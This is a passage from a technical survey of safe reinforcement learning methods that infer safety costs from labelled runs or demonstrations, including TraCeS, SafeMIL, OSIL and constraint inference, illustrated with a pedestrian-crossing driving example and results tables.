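The new condition is stricter than the old one. Suppose nine runs out of ten have *P*_T = 1 and the tenth is the crossing run, with 0.29. The average probability is 0.93, which meets the target of 0.9, but the average cost is 1.24/10 = 0.124, which is over the limit. The difference is larger when the estimator is certain. If every violating run has a cost of 7 and every other run has none, the limit allows only 1.5% of runs to violate the constraint, although the designer would accept up to 10%.

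However, TraCeS also discounts later costs in practice, which loosens the constraint. With γ = 0.99, a violation 100 steps into the run counts for 37% of its cost. The discounted total can therefore be within the limit when the undiscounted total isn't, so Jensen's inequality no longer guarantees that the original condition holds.

On four tasks, setting *d* to 0.99, 0.9 or 0.8 gave broadly similar results, although average cost on one task rose slightly above 25 at 0.8. At 0.5, average cost exceeded 25 on all four tasks.

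### Results on twelve control tasks

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on four Circle tasks, four tasks with a speed limit and four tasks in which a simulated robot has to run. The true cost of each step was 0 or 1, and a script labelled a trajectory as a violation when its total cost exceeded 25. TraCeS received neither the costs nor the limit, RLSF received only the limit, and PPO-Lagrangian, which served as an oracle, received both.

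The TraCeS paper also includes a zero-knowledge baseline, which receives the same kind of information as TraCeS but learns an ordinary cost for each step and a limit for the total. A weakness of this design is that many combinations of costs and limits fit the labels, because adding the same constant to the limit and to a run's total cost leaves the prediction unchanged.

Each entry below gives reward, then average cost, then the number of runs labelled. RLSF's software doesn't support the running tasks.

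| Task | Oracle | RLSF | Zero-knowledge baseline | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle 1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 / 3,244 | 40.2 / 25.3 / 12,000 | 43.2 / 16.2 / 5,830 |
| Point Circle 2 | 41.7 / 29.1 | 39.9 / 2.6 / 3,422 | 40.2 / 22.7 / 12,000 | 41.1 / 19.8 / 5,465 |
| Car Circle 1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 / 7,479 | 18.0 / 28.2 / 12,000 | 17.4 / 11.3 / 4,005 |
| Car Circle 2 | 16.2 / 28.3 | 13.7 / 20.2 / 7,601 | 15.3 / 44.0 / 12,000 | 15.2 / 11.9 / 4,341 |
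| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,221 / 5.8 / 9,036 | 3,097 / 20.3 / 6,000 | 2,885 / 19.5 / 4,657 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,469 / 0.5 / 4,349 | 2,624 / 99.7 / 6,000 | 2,373 / 22.4 / 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,578 / 20.4 / 6,690 | 1,620 / 284.2 / 6,000 | 1,611 / 17.1 / 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 / 15,227 | 2,491 / 16.7 / 6,000 | 2,211 / 24.1 / 5,735 |
| Ant Run | 684 / 25.4 | not run | 655 / 33.3 / 6,000 | 591 / 21.4 / 6,521 |
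| Ball Run | 580 / 17.8 | not run | 486 / 35.3 / 6,000 | 457 / 24.7 / 2,627 |
| Car Run | 578 / 22.0 | not run | 569 / 13.3 / 6,000 | 568 / 23.3 / 8,832 |
| Drone Run | 459 / 33.2 | not run | 446 / 18.1 / 6,000 | 440 / 13.6 / 3,494 |

TraCeS is the only method in the table whose average cost stayed within 25 on all twelve tasks. The oracle exceeded the limit on five and the zero-knowledge baseline on seven. (Another oracle method, CPPO-PID, stayed within the limit on all four running tasks and earned about as much reward as TraCeS on three of them, and more on Ant Run.)

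TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF on six of the eight tasks they shared. It earned less on Half-Cheetah and Walker2d, where RLSF's cost was also close to zero. On the two Point Circle tasks, TraCeS used more labelled runs than RLSF. With 3,000, slightly fewer than RLSF had, its reward fell to 40.6 and 39.9, and it lost its advantage on both. The number of runs also understates how much labelling TraCeS received, because it had a series of checkpoint labels for each run, while RLSF had only one label.

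The zero-knowledge baseline was unreliable, but it earned more reward than TraCeS on four of the five tasks where it stayed within the limit. The margin was largest on Walker2d and negligible on Car Run, where TraCeS used nearly 3,000 more labelled runs.

With 1,000 labelled runs, TraCeS still stayed within 25 on every task, while the baseline did so on two. Reward fell on most tasks, and on Walker2d it dropped from 2,211 to 1,657.

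All these costs are averages, but TraCeS is designed to limit the share of runs that contain a violation. An average of 24.7 with a limit of 25 could include many runs above the limit. The agents also exceeded the limit during training, before the estimator and policy had settled. Low and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adding a separate safety filter.

### Fewer, noisier and human labels

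Low and colleagues tested how much the checkpoints matter by spacing them further apart while keeping the number of labelled runs at 1,000. Increasing the spacing from 20 steps to 100 raised Hopper's average cost from 18.0 to 26.3 and Walker2d's from 22.6 to 28.0. Ant did slightly better with the wider spacing. They suggest that good performance on Walker2d involves moving close to the speed limit, so small errors in the scores matter more there.

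They then removed the checkpoints and gave each run one label at the end. Even with 5,000 labelled runs, the average cost was 50.8 on Half-Cheetah and 26.6 on Ant Run, compared with 21.3 and 23.0 for 1,000 runs with a checkpoint every 20 steps. Results on Ant were about as good as before, and Car Run stayed well within the limit but earned less reward.

In another test, a fixed share of the labels was wrong.

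| Average cost with wrong labels at a rate of | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| Ant Run | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| Car Run | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

Low and colleagues conclude that the cost stays near or below the limit with up to 10% wrong labels, although Hopper's cost was well over the limit at 5%. They expect noise to make TraCeS more cautious, because noisy labels make the estimated probabilities vary more, which widens the gap in Jensen's inequality. The two running tasks fit that explanation up to 10%, since both reward and cost fell.

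Their noise test changes labels at random, but human errors often have a pattern. For example, reviewers may become stricter as they gain experience. Low and colleagues acknowledge that TraCeS assumes a reasonably consistent labelling rule and might need recalibration if the rule changes over time.

In one experiment, the agent had to keep the simulated Half-Cheetah upright for 150 steps, and a human labeller marked any episode with a fall as a violation. There was no reward, so the agent learned only from the labels. Each method had three training runs, with 100 labelled episodes in each. The labeller judged the results without knowing which method had produced them.

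| Method | Runs without a fall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| TraCeS | 66.7% | 17.0 |
| RLSF | 50.0% | 8.2 |
| Zero-knowledge baseline | 33.3% | 26.2 |

The ranking is tentative because there were only three training runs and the results varied widely. A fall is also easy to recognise, and nobody asked the labeller what caused it, so the study tests learning from human labels but not whether the method can identify the actions that led to a fall.

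### The moment of violation gets the blame

Low and colleagues check their scores against the true costs. The estimated probability of no violation drops quickly as a run's total cost passes the limit of 25. They also divide the average score in each five-step window by the average over the whole run. This ratio is usually highest in the five steps just after the total passes the limit, then falls. During long stretches with no true cost, the scores are much lower than average. On these measures, TraCeS locates violations well, with a slight delay.

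However, the step that takes a run over the limit may not be the only cause of the violation. Suppose a run has 26 unsafe steps, each with a cost of 1, and removing one would not affect the others. Without any one of them, the total would have been 25, which is within the limit. Each is therefore a but-for cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1. TraCeS tends to give the highest score to the last unsafe step, because that is when the run became a violation. The earlier ones often get smaller spikes.

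A better estimator would remove those smaller spikes. If the labels mark whether a violation has happened yet, and the record contains enough information to determine this, a perfect estimator gives a probability of 1 until the violation and 0 from then on. Every ratio before the violation is then 1, so every earlier step has a cost of zero. In the crossing example, the costs of 0.02 for the acceleration and 0.01 for the glance would disappear. They came from the estimator's uncertainty about the labelling rule, not from what either action led to.

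Low and colleagues describe the scores as surrogates for use in training a policy, not as the true costs recovered from the labels.

TraCeS uses its cost critic to trace costs back to earlier actions. The critic is a separate network that estimates the total future cost from each state, given the current state and the estimator's summary of the past. Suppose that in simulation, one in 50 fast approaches to the crossing ends in a near-miss with a cost of 7, and no slow approach does. The critic can learn that the expected future cost is 0.14 after accelerating and zero otherwise, and the policy can then learn to approach more slowly.

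To do this, the critic has to connect a cost to actions taken many steps earlier, and the delay makes this difficult. An estimator that locates violations more precisely makes it harder in one respect, because fewer steps have any cost and the critic has to propagate each cost back over more steps.

### One label at the end

When a whole run has only one label, even the moment of violation is uncertain. If the estimator gives the crossing run a probability of 0.29, any set of costs that adds up to 1.24 fits the label equally well. The estimator could assign the full 1.24 to the acceleration or to the last moment before the car stops.

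Other runs can narrow this down if they share some of the same steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) does this in a setting where the learner receives a total for each run instead of a safe-or-unsafe label. Each run gives one equation, in which the unknown values of its steps add up to the observed total. The method finds the values that best fit all the equations. If one run contains an acceleration and a glance and has a total of 1, any split between them fits. If another run contains only the acceleration and has a total of 0.7, the glance must account for the other 0.3.

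This works because a step has the same value in every run. In TraCeS, a step's score depends on the summary of everything before it, so the same acceleration can score differently after a quiet trip than after a busy one. If all runs are the same length and have only a final label, the estimator could store everything in its summary, score every step except the last as zero, and put the whole score on the last. It would then match every label without showing which steps raised the chance of a violation. Checkpoint labels rule this out because the estimator must also give the right probability partway through the run.

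Theoretical results show that an agent can learn from final labels. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, prove this for one yes-or-no label per run, assuming that the labels follow a model of a known form with unknown parameters. Their algorithm's average shortfall against the best policy shrinks towards zero as it gains experience. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) studies feedback given at the end of each of several segments of a run, which falls between labelling every step and labelling only the whole run. These results concern how well the agent eventually performs, and an agent can perform well while dividing blame wrongly among the steps, as long as the errors don't change which policy looks best.

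### Forecasting a violation instead of detecting one

TraCeS could assign some of the blame to earlier steps if it estimated the probability of a violation by the end of the run instead of by the current step. Suppose near-misses follow 1% of slow approaches to the crossing and 3% of fast ones. With perfect end-of-run estimates, speeding up from a slow approach to a fast one would get a score of 0.02, the increase in the probability. With perfect estimates for the current step, it would get a score of 0, because nothing has gone wrong yet.

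*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with a method called RCI, which applies RUDDER to safety costs and learns from a fixed set of recordings. A program labels each recording and cuts it off at the first unsafe step. A recurrent network then predicts the label from the part of the recording seen so far, and each step's cost is the change in the prediction.

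As with RUDDER, the best policy stays the same however inaccurate the predictions are. That guarantee is useful for training, but it holds even if the method assigns the cost to the wrong steps. Gelo and colleagues claim that, in practice, spreading the cost over earlier steps makes the critic's task easier.

They tested this on simulated highway driving and a robot arm, with 5,000 recorded runs for each, none of them from people. On the highway, a run counted as unsafe when the car came within a set distance of another vehicle, which is similar to a near-miss. A critic trained on the original labels assigned almost no cost to any position except the unsafe one, even when the car was already dangerously near another. With RCI, the estimated cost rose gradually as the car approached traffic. Gelo and colleagues report that RCI cut violations roughly fivefold across the two tasks, with no statistically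 significant loss of reward. The highway test of reward used only five training runs per method, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss.

The published loss function scores only the network's prediction for the complete recording. Since every unsafe recording ends at the violation, a network could fit the labels by recognising the unsafe final step. It would then put the whole cost on that step, as a perfect TraCeS estimator would. In the three highway runs shown in detail, some of the cost went to earlier steps, but the loss function doesn't require this.

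Gelo and colleagues state that RCI captures statistical rather than causal associations and identifies risky situations rather than hazardous actions. In the crossing example, RCI would probably share RUDDER's fault of assigning most of the cost to the moment the pedestrian steps out.

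## Learning from a few bad demonstrations and many unsorted ones: SafeMIL

RLSF and TraCeS request new labels while an agent practises. A company that has only old driving recordings may not be able to collect new labels or let an agent practise. It might have 50 recordings of near-misses that drivers reported, and thousands of other recordings that nobody has reviewed. The files contain no cost or reward values, and letting an untested system drive to collect more data would be dangerous. Researchers call learning from data like this offline safe imitation learning.

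The methods below assume that the known bad runs succeeded at the task and failed only on safety. Near-misses fit this assumption better than accidents, because a driver who nearly hits somebody usually still completes the trip. The unsorted recordings contain both safe and unsafe runs, so behaviour cloning on all of them would also copy the unsafe behaviour.

### SafeDICE: subtracting the bad behaviour

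If a policy is trained to be as unlike the bad runs as possible, training can diverge, because the usual measure of difference between two distributions has no upper limit. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) rejected the approach for this reason in *SafeDICE*, though Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024) later found a workable version in *UNIQ*. Another problem is that a near-miss consists mostly of ordinary driving, which a policy has no reason to avoid.

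SafeDICE uses subtraction instead. Let *d*(*s*, *a*) be the share of time spent taking action *a* in state *s*, and let *q* be the share of bad behaviour in the unsorted set. If that set is a mixture of one good policy and one bad one, then

$$d_{\text{good}} = \frac{d_{\text{unsorted}} - q\, d_{\text{bad}}}{1-q}$$

Nobody knows *q*, so SafeDICE estimates it as the smallest value of *d*_unsorted / *d*_bad over all states and actions. This ratio equals *q* for any action that the bad policy takes and the good policy never does. SafeDICE then clones the unsorted runs, giving more weight to the steps that the good policy would take.

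To illustrate how this affects blame, I reuse the 100 invented drives from the discussion of RLSF. Ten of them were near-misses, and I assume that the known bad set has the same driving habits as those ten. For simplicity, the table counts drives instead of time.

| Action | Known bad set | Unsorted set | After subtraction, true *q* (0.10) | After subtraction, estimated *q* (0.13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
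| Hard braking | 90% | 12% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Accelerating towards the crossing | 100% | 40% | 33% | 31% |

With the true *q*, subtraction recovers the habits of the 90 safe drivers exactly, but those drivers also accelerated a third of the time. With the estimated *q*, subtraction removes hard braking, because it has the smallest ratio and the estimate is chosen to bring the action with the smallest ratio to zero. Jang and colleagues prove that the overall error is small if the good policy almost never takes some action typical of the bad one, but in this example the small error removes the hard braking that prevents collisions.

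On five simulated tasks, SafeDICE had lower average costs than the methods compared with it. Jang and colleagues made each unsorted set from demonstrations by two trained agents, one that respected the constraint and one that didn't, so the data matched the assumption of two policies.

### Labels on bags

RLSF's problem is a form of multiple-instance learning, where only bags of items have labels. If each of the *K* items in a bag has a hidden label *y*ₖ of 0 or 1, the label of the bag is

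$$Y = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if every } y_k = 0 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The items have no order and don't depend on one another. Some methods try only to predict the labels of new bags, while others try to recover the labels of the individual items, which is harder and more like assigning blame.

For a near-miss, the natural choice would be to treat the run as the bag and its steps as the items. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *SafeMIL*, make the items whole runs instead. An item has label 1 if the run is good. A bag drawn from the known bad set contains no good runs, so its label is 0. A bag drawn from the unsorted set has label 1 if it contains at least one good run, and the chance of that is

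$$1 - q^{K}$$

where *q* is now the share of bad runs in the unsorted set. If only 10% of the unsorted runs are good, the chance is 0.57 for a bag of 8 and over 0.99 for a bag of 64. With large enough bags, the learner can therefore treat every unsorted bag as containing something better than the bad bags do, without knowing which run it is.

### From a bag to a single step

SafeMIL trains a network ĉ(*s*, *a*) that gives each step a cost between 0 and 1. The score of a bag *B* is the average total cost of its runs:

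$$\text{Score}(B) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau \in B}\;\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,\hat c(s_t,a_t)$$

Training repeatedly draws a bad bag and an unsorted bag and adjusts the network so that the bad one scores higher. The loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things by comparing them in pairs:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\text{Score}(B_{\text{bad}})}}{e^{\text{Score}(B_{\text{bad}})} + e^{\text{Score}(B_{\text{unsorted}})}}$$

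If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the bad bag scores higher by 3, the loss is 0.05.

SafeMIL learns the costs of individual steps only through their sum, so any division of the cost among steps that leaves the totals unchanged fits equally well. The same is true of TraCeS when each run has one final label.

What the network learns about an action follows from how often the action occurs in each set. For large bags, training raises the cost of a step roughly in proportion to

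$$n_{\text{bad}}(s,a) - n_{\text{unsorted}}(s,a)$$

where *n* is the average number of times the step occurs per run. In the 100 drives, the difference is 0.9 − 0.12 = 0.78 for hard braking and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for accelerating. Both are positive, so both costs rise. RLSF cleared the acceleration because it usually ended safely. SafeMIL would blame it, since it is more common in near-misses than elsewhere, but would blame the brake as well. The same goes for anything else that is more common in the bad runs, such as a wet road or a particular street.

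Once the costs are trained, SafeMIL uses them to weight the unsorted runs for behaviour cloning. Each run τ gets one weight,

$$w(\tau) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

where a smaller β makes the weights more unequal. With β at 0.5, the value used in the experiments, a run with a total cost of 0.5 has a weight of 0.37 and a run with a total of 2 has a weight of 0.018. Every step in the run shares that weight, so the braking and the acceleration lose influence together. Even if the weights removed every near-miss from the 100 drives and kept every safe one, the policy would still learn to accelerate on a third of approaches.

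The discount makes these weights a poor fit for near-misses because it builds up from the start of the recording. Burnwal and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so by the published formula a dangerous step 500 steps in counts for less than 1% of its cost. That matters little when a robot is speeding throughout a run, but it could give a near-miss at the end of a long drive almost no weight.

### What if the bad runs are not alike?

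Burnwal and colleagues prove that a bad bag scores higher than an unsorted bag with probability 1 − *q*^*K*, assuming that all bad runs have similar costs. If those costs vary widely, the probability can be much lower. Suppose good runs cost 10, bad runs cost either 50 or 150 with equal probability, and 10% of the unsorted runs are good. One good run in a bag of 64 lowers the average cost by less than 2, which chance differences among the bad runs can easily hide. A bad bag then has the higher true cost only about 83% of the time, compared with the 99.9% the theorem would give. With bags of 128, the figure rises to about 92%.

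Larger bags reduce this noise, but they can't help if the known bad runs are milder than the bad runs in the unsorted set. If the known set contains only near-misses and the unsorted set also contains a few collisions, the moment of impact never occurs in the known set, so its *n*_bad is zero and training pushes its cost down. A network might still give collisions a high cost because they resemble near-misses.

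The experiments hardly tested either problem. Burnwal and colleagues used only recordings of simulated robots from a public collection that earned more than half the maximum reward. They called a run bad if its safety cost was in the top quarter and good if it was in the bottom quarter, and left out the middle half. The average cost of bad runs was 7 to 27 times that of good ones, depending on the task. A run that was safe except for two seconds would probably have been in the half they left out.

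### Six tasks and a median

Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six tasks, three with a speed limit and three that involved moving a robot around boundaries or obstacles. For each task, the learner had 50 known bad runs and 200 unsorted ones. They compared SafeMIL with SafeDICE, two other forms of weighted cloning (DWBC and T-REX), and cloning everything, and trained each method with five random seeds. DWBC trains a classifier to tell bad steps from unsorted ones, and T-REX learns from pairs of single fragments, much as SafeMIL would with a bag size of one.

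The table gives average cost above that of an agent trained on the true rewards and costs, so lower is safer.

| Task | Cloning everything | DWBC | T-REX | SafeDICE | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 14.7 | 18.9 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 118.4 | 60.4 | 142.6 | 10.2 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 44.6 | 25.7 | 41.0 | 0.9 |
| Point Circle 2 | 83.4 | 84.7 | 4.8 | 65.4 | 39.2 |
| Point Goal 1 | 10.3 | 15.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 5.6 |
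| Point Button 1 | −10.7 | −15.4 | −15.1 | −11.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was clearly the safest method on the three speed-limited tasks, and its reward stayed close to that of the agent with full information. It was also the safest on Point Goal 1, but it earned less reward there than any other imitation method. On Point Circle 2, its excess cost was eight times that of T-REX. On Point Button 1, it did no better than cloning everything, and its excess cost in the worst fifth of runs was 97.2, the highest of the five methods, while T-REX had the lowest at 65.1.

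Burnwal and colleagues report a median 3.7-fold improvement over the best competing method. The median is taken over six ratios (0.12, 0.51, 1.86, 5.54, 5.97 and 29.88), so it falls in a wide gap between 1.86 and 5.54. These are also ratios of excess cost, which can exaggerate a difference. On Ant, the excess costs of 25.7 and 0.9 differ by a factor of about 30, but if the agent with full information had a cost of 15, the total costs would differ by a factor of only 2.6. On Point Button 1, every excess is negative, so a ratio means very little.

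### What the variations say about blame

In the main experiments, each bag held 128 random fragments of 5 or 10 steps rather than whole runs. Some fragments of a bad run are harmless, and SafeMIL relies on the average over the bag to make up for this.

Burnwal and colleagues also tried fragments of 1, 5 and 10 steps on Swimmer and Point Goal 1 and found similar safety with each, so the danger was presumably visible in single steps. This makes sense for Swimmer, where one state shows whether the robot is over the speed limit. But the test couldn't have shown a benefit from considering how one step led to another, because ĉ evaluates each step alone and the score only adds up the results.

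They then replaced the weight for each run with a weight for each step, 1 − ĉ(*s*, *a*). This should have helped if the step costs located faults well, because the policy could learn from the good parts of bad runs and ignore the bad parts of good ones. Step weights did marginally better on Swimmer, and run weights did on Point Goal 1. The step costs may not have been accurate enough to add anything, or discarding runs that were unsafe for long stretches may have been enough. Burnwal and colleagues did not report this comparison for Point Circle 2, where T-REX, which weights single steps, did so much better.

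### When the difference is one early action

If two drives past the crossing are identical until one driver accelerates, comparing their totals cancels the steps they share. This leaves the acceleration and everything that followed from it, say 30 steps of speeding up, 50 steps at 20 m/s and 25 steps of hard braking. Apart from the discount, the loss raises the cost of all 105 steps equally, so the acceleration gets 29% of the blame. This is better than nothing, but the comparison can't separate the action from its consequences.

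Pairs this well matched are rare in real recordings, and an early action can also be brief. If the glance lasts one second in a three-minute drive recorded ten times a second, only about one of the 128 five-step fragments in a bad bag will contain any of it. The learner would need many bags from many different near-misses to distinguish the glance from whatever else those drives had in common, and 50 bad runs might not be enough.

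### OSIL: adding a critic

In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) do not assume that every unsorted run is either clearly good or clearly bad. They criticise SafeDICE for needing that assumption, although they tested SafeMIL on data with the same two groups. For OSIL, the unsorted set included every run with more than half the maximum reward, whatever its cost.

OSIL learns its costs from pairs of five-step fragments, one from a bad run and one from an unsorted run, with the same pairwise loss. An additional contrastive loss makes the network represent steps from the same fragment similarly and steps from different fragments differently. Removing this contrastive loss led to higher costs on every task except Swimmer. But the loss has a drawback for assigning blame. Steps with similar representations get similar costs, so a brake and the moment just before it would be hard to tell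 apart.

The more important change is a cost critic like the one in TraCeS, except that its estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), is for a particular action in a state. OSIL trains it on the recordings by temporal-difference learning and uses it in the loss for the policy:

$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big(\log \pi(a\mid s)\big) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big(Q(s,\pi(s))\big)$$

The first term is behaviour cloning, and the second penalises actions that lead to cost later. The penalty α grows when the policy's actions appear to have a higher cost than the recorded ones.

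OSIL's critic can trace the cost of a near-miss back to earlier actions, which SafeMIL has no way to do. Suppose the network assigns no cost to accelerating, but a total cost of 5 to the dangerous steps in a near-miss. In the 100 drives, 10 of the 40 accelerations led to a near-miss. If the policy drives like the recorded drivers and future costs aren't discounted, the critic would assign a cost of 10/40 × 5 = 1.25 to accelerating and 0 to holding a steady speed. This difference would push the policy to approach more slowly.

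Braking is still a problem. If no recorded driver carried on towards the pedestrian, the critic has to estimate the cost of doing so without data, and the network may already have given braking a high cost. The cloning term pulls the policy back towards what the drivers did, so the outcome depends partly on α.

On the six tasks, OSIL's costs were close to those of an agent trained on the true rewards and costs, and Burnwal and colleagues report an improvement of nearly 2.8 times over the best competing method. They did not compare OSIL with SafeMIL, so the results don't show whether the critic improved on it.

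The appendices to *OSIL* compare the learned costs with the true ones, totalled over whole runs. The totals matched well on Walker2d, Ant and Point Circle 2 and partly on the other three tasks, but a cost function that assigned costs to the wrong steps could also have produced matching totals. Replacing the learned costs with the true ones made almost no difference on the speed-limited tasks, but it improved results on Point Circle 2 and raised the reward on the other two navigation tasks.

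OSIL did worse on Point Circle 2 as the number of known bad runs fell from 50 to 5. It still beat the other methods when 20% of the known bad runs were actually picked at random from the unsorted set. But when the bad set also included runs that had failed at the task, no method learned a safe policy on either task tested. A small set can't cover the many ways to fail. For driving, this is a reason to keep crashes that ended the trip separate from near-misses.

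In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) doubt that learners should try to recover costs from an unsorted mixture. They consider such estimates unreliable and point out that many cost functions can explain the same demonstrations. Their method uses two separate sets of human demonstrations, one of safe runs and one of high-performing runs, and copies the high-performing runs only where their actions also appear in the safe set. This avoids deciding which step of a bad run was at fault, but somebody has to collect demonstrations known to be safe.

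## Inferring what is forbidden from what careful people avoid

When a competent person passes up a better route to the same goal, such as a shorter or quicker one, something on that route was probably off limits. This inference needs no labelled bad demonstrations, but it does require knowing what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, because that determines which routes were better. It also assumes the demonstrator was good at achieving it.

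### Blame by elimination

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this inference into an algorithm. It takes a set of safe demonstrations, the quantity each demonstrator was trying to keep low, such as path length, and a model of how the vehicle moves. It then works in four steps:

1. For each demonstration, find other runs with the same start and goal that the vehicle could really perform and that are cheaper.
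2. Divide the possible states into cells, and mark every cell that a demonstration visited as safe.
3. Require at least one unsafe cell on every cheaper run, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it.
4. Search for a set of unsafe cells that meets all these conditions.

The cells don't have to be places. They can also be combinations of speed and distance, for example. If *O*(*z*) is 1 when cell *z* is unsafe and 0 when it is safe, the conditions are

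$$\sum_{z \,\in\, \text{safe run}} O(z) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{cheaper run}} O(z) \ge 1$$

for every safe run and every cheaper run. Finding whole numbers that satisfy conditions like these is called integer programming, and standard software can do it.

This method assigns credit by elimination. Suppose demonstrators avoid a higher-reward route through cells A, B and C, so at least one of those cells is unsafe. If safe demonstrations visited A and C, the unsafe cell must be B. If they visited only A, then B, C or both could be unsafe, and we can't tell which from the demonstrations.

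Chou and colleagues illustrate this on a 25-cell grid with a U-shaped unsafe region, where the demonstrators take the shortest safe path. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible unsafe sets.

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets that fit the safe runs | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Sets that also fit the cheaper runs | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

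After four demonstrations, eight cells remain unvisited, which gives the 256 sets in the first row. The shorter runs prove that six of the eight are unsafe. At least one of the other two is unsafe, but every shorter route through one also crosses the other, so three possibilities remain. More demonstrations by people who want short paths would not narrow these down.

On larger problems, the algorithm randomly samples runs that score better than the demonstration, but most of them reveal little. If such a run passes through eight unvisited cells, it shows only that at least one of them is unsafe, which rules out one of the 256 possible combinations of safe and unsafe cells. Chou and colleagues therefore also sample runs that differ from the demonstration only in a short stretch or a single state. If changing one state makes the run score better, the new state must be unsafe. This is like counterfactual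 replay in reverse, since it starts from a safe run and infers that the altered version would have been unsafe, without simulating any harm.

Chou and colleagues show that the method can prove a state unsafe only if it lies within one time step's travel of the edge of an unsafe region. For a car at 20 m/s recorded ten times a second, that is the outer 2 m of the region. Any claim about the interior depends on an assumption about the region's shape. Straight stretches of a demonstration give no information about unsafe states if the aim is a short path, because no shorter path exists.

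### The most likely prohibition

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for demonstrators who don't always choose the best route. They assume that people take a run τ with a probability that rises with its reward *R*(τ), as long as the run breaks no constraint in the set *C*:

$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z(C)}$$

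Here β measures how consistently people choose high rewards, and *Z*(*C*) is the sum of e^{β*R*} over all the runs that *C* permits. The most likely constraints are those that make the demonstrations most probable. Since the demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, these are the constraints that make *Z* smallest without ruling out any demonstration.

Suppose the direct road takes 10 minutes, a detour takes 12, the reward is minus the number of minutes and β is 1. A driver who is free to use either road takes the detour 12% of the time, so the probability of ten detours in a row is about 6 in 10 billion. If the direct road is closed, the probability is 1. The calculation assumes the trips are independent, which they aren't if one person drove them all out of habit.

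With no limit on *C*, the best solution is always to forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time, each on a single state, action or feature. They begin with the one that rules out the most probable undemonstrated runs and stop when another constraint would improve the fit only slightly.

Researchers tested the method on 16 volunteers walking across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into one-foot squares and had already learned a reward from people crossing the empty room. The method found the obstacle, but it forbade only some of the obstacle's squares and also forbade three empty ones.

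In a simulated grid, the method recovered several constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so agents would hardly ever have made that move even if it had been allowed, and its absence from the demonstrations wasn't surprising.

This blind spot is useful at the pedestrian crossing, because it can keep the method from giving the brake the blame that RLSF and SafeMIL gave it. If the reward is a short journey, drivers have little reason to brake hard on an open road, so the method can't infer a prohibition from how seldom careful drivers do it. Accelerating towards the crossing does save time, so if careful drivers don't do it, the method will treat it as possibly forbidden. The brake could still be blamed, because driving fast and braking late can also be quicker than slowing down early. The method would also miss the glance at the phone,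 which doesn't shorten the journey, unless the reward includes the value of reading a message.

### Inverse constrained reinforcement learning

A list of forbidden squares is impractical for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's objective and gives its name to a family of methods, usually shortened to ICRL. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, describe the version in which a network φ(*s*, *a*), with values between 0 and 1, gives the probability that a step is safe. For *N* demonstrations, training maximises

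$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(R(\tau_i) + \sum_t \log \varphi(s_t,a_t)\Big) - N \log Z_\varphi$$

where *Z*_φ adds up e^{*R*(τ)} over all possible runs, each multiplied by the product of φ over its steps. The first part raises φ on the steps people took. The second lowers it on steps that appear in high-reward runs. Training alternates between updating φ and updating a policy that seeks reward under the current constraint. Blame falls on whatever the policy does more often than the demonstrators.

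Papadopoulos and Vouros object to judging a run by this product because a single unfamiliar step can make the whole run look unsafe, which may make the agent too cautious. But a run with a very high reward can still look attractive even if φ is only about 0.5 for some of its steps.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the approach to systems where actions have uncertain results. Its algorithm estimates the demonstrators' tolerance for risk along with the constraints. This matters for driving because even a careful driver accepts some risk from pedestrians.

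### Why one task is not enough

When demonstrations cover only one task, such as driving from home to work, a learner tends to forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. Training usually encourages the policy to try a variety of actions, so it visits every state it can reach. The learner can then best distinguish the policy from the demonstrator by forbidding every state the demonstrator never visited.

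Their remedy is to use several tasks with different rewards but the same constraint. A trip to the shops clears streets that the trip to work left under suspicion. If *J*(π, *c*) is the total cost of a policy π under a cost function *c*, the learner repeatedly looks for the *c* that maximises

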